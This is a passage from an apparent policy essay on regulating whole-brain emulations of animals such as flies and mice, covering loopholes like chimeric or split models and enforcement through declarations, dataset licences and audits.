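The finished model would also be easy to move. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take 2 to 4.5 hours, while copying the raw images would take about two years, even with the best available compression.

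A regulator should therefore concentrate on the scan and the dataset. It is too late to do this for the fly, since the *Doom* project appeared three days after the map, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse. The approach will become less reliable if methods like E11 Bio's, which use ordinary light microscopes, make mapping cheap. It also won't stop a team from inferring the connections statistically, as the Fugaku team did, though the resulting copy would be much less accurate.

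### Ways around the rules

A developer might escape a rule that listed "mouse emulations" and "rat emulations" by combining a mouse's cortex with a rat's brainstem, since the model would belong to neither species. Combining animals isn't always evasion, as the original worm connectome used data from several worms. The law could close this gap by covering any model that took a substantial part of its wiring from a protected animal, and applying the strictest rule for any of the animals involved.

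Editing is harder to deal with. Park's foragers began as a fly connectome, but Park removed most of the visual system and merged most of the remaining neurons into 512 groups, keeping 1,000 memory neurons separate. Evolution then added and removed connections over 600 generations of 512 foragers each, so a single population went through about 300,000 short lives.

These foragers have too few neurons to reach a neuron threshold and are too heavily edited to count as a copy of a fly. Unlike Eon's fly, they can learn through a simulated dopamine signal and must find food to keep up their energy. Some also face predators or toxic food. There is little reason to think that a brain of about 1,500 units feels anything, but someone could do the same with a mouse's wiring. The ban Birch sketches would still cover the foragers, because it includes artificially evolved nervous systems. A narrower law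 could require a review whenever someone starts from an animal's wiring and adds learning and needs, however much of the wiring later changes.

A company might also run the cortex on one computer and the brainstem on another, and describe them as two regional models. Delays between the computers wouldn't necessarily stop the halves from working together, because both can run slower than real time. The law should treat models that exchange signals as one model, and the inspector could check network records for the connection.

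Moving the work abroad is the simplest way to avoid the rules. A country could still punish its own companies for running a forbidden emulation on rented foreign computers, but it could do little about a foreign company that already had the data.

### Declarations, dataset licences and audits

| Method | Whom it would probably catch | Whom it would probably miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Laboratories that want to publish or stay within the law | Anyone willing to lie | Some paperwork |
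| Dataset licence | Anyone who needs a new mammal map | People with leaked copies or models built without a map | Slower and less open research |
| Outside audit | Known laboratories that make false declarations | Laboratories nobody knows about | Expert staff and secret test data |

Self-declaration is the only practical method for hobbyists. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that a declaration misstated a model's wiring than to prove that the model felt pain. However, outsiders can't check a declaration about an unpublished model such as Eon's fly.

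A dataset licence would require users to give their names, not share the map, declare any attempt to run the whole brain and accept audits. Laboratories already have to accept some conditions to use the early Fish Fire&Wire data. The strictest version would keep the full mouse map on its owner's computers. Researchers would send their analyses there and receive the results, so they could still study a single circuit without anyone downloading the whole map. Some scientists would find this a serious nuisance, and it would make the map harder to check independently. It seems excessive while nobody can turn a mouse map into a working emulation, but it would be of little use once the map was public.

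Companies would probably resist audits to protect their trade secrets. Birch points to animal research in Britain, where scientists must justify their plans to independent panel members who have to keep what they learn confidential. An auditor of emulations could work under the same obligation. The auditor would also need recordings that no developer had seen, because a developer could fit a model to any public data. For a mouse emulation, this would mean harming a small number of living mice to record from them, and keeping the results secret.

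The most sensible combination is declarations from everyone, licences for complete maps of mammal brains, and audits of any laboratory that wants to run an emulation of a whole mammal brain. A public or charitable funder could start before any new law is passed by adding the data conditions to its next grant for mapping a mouse brain.
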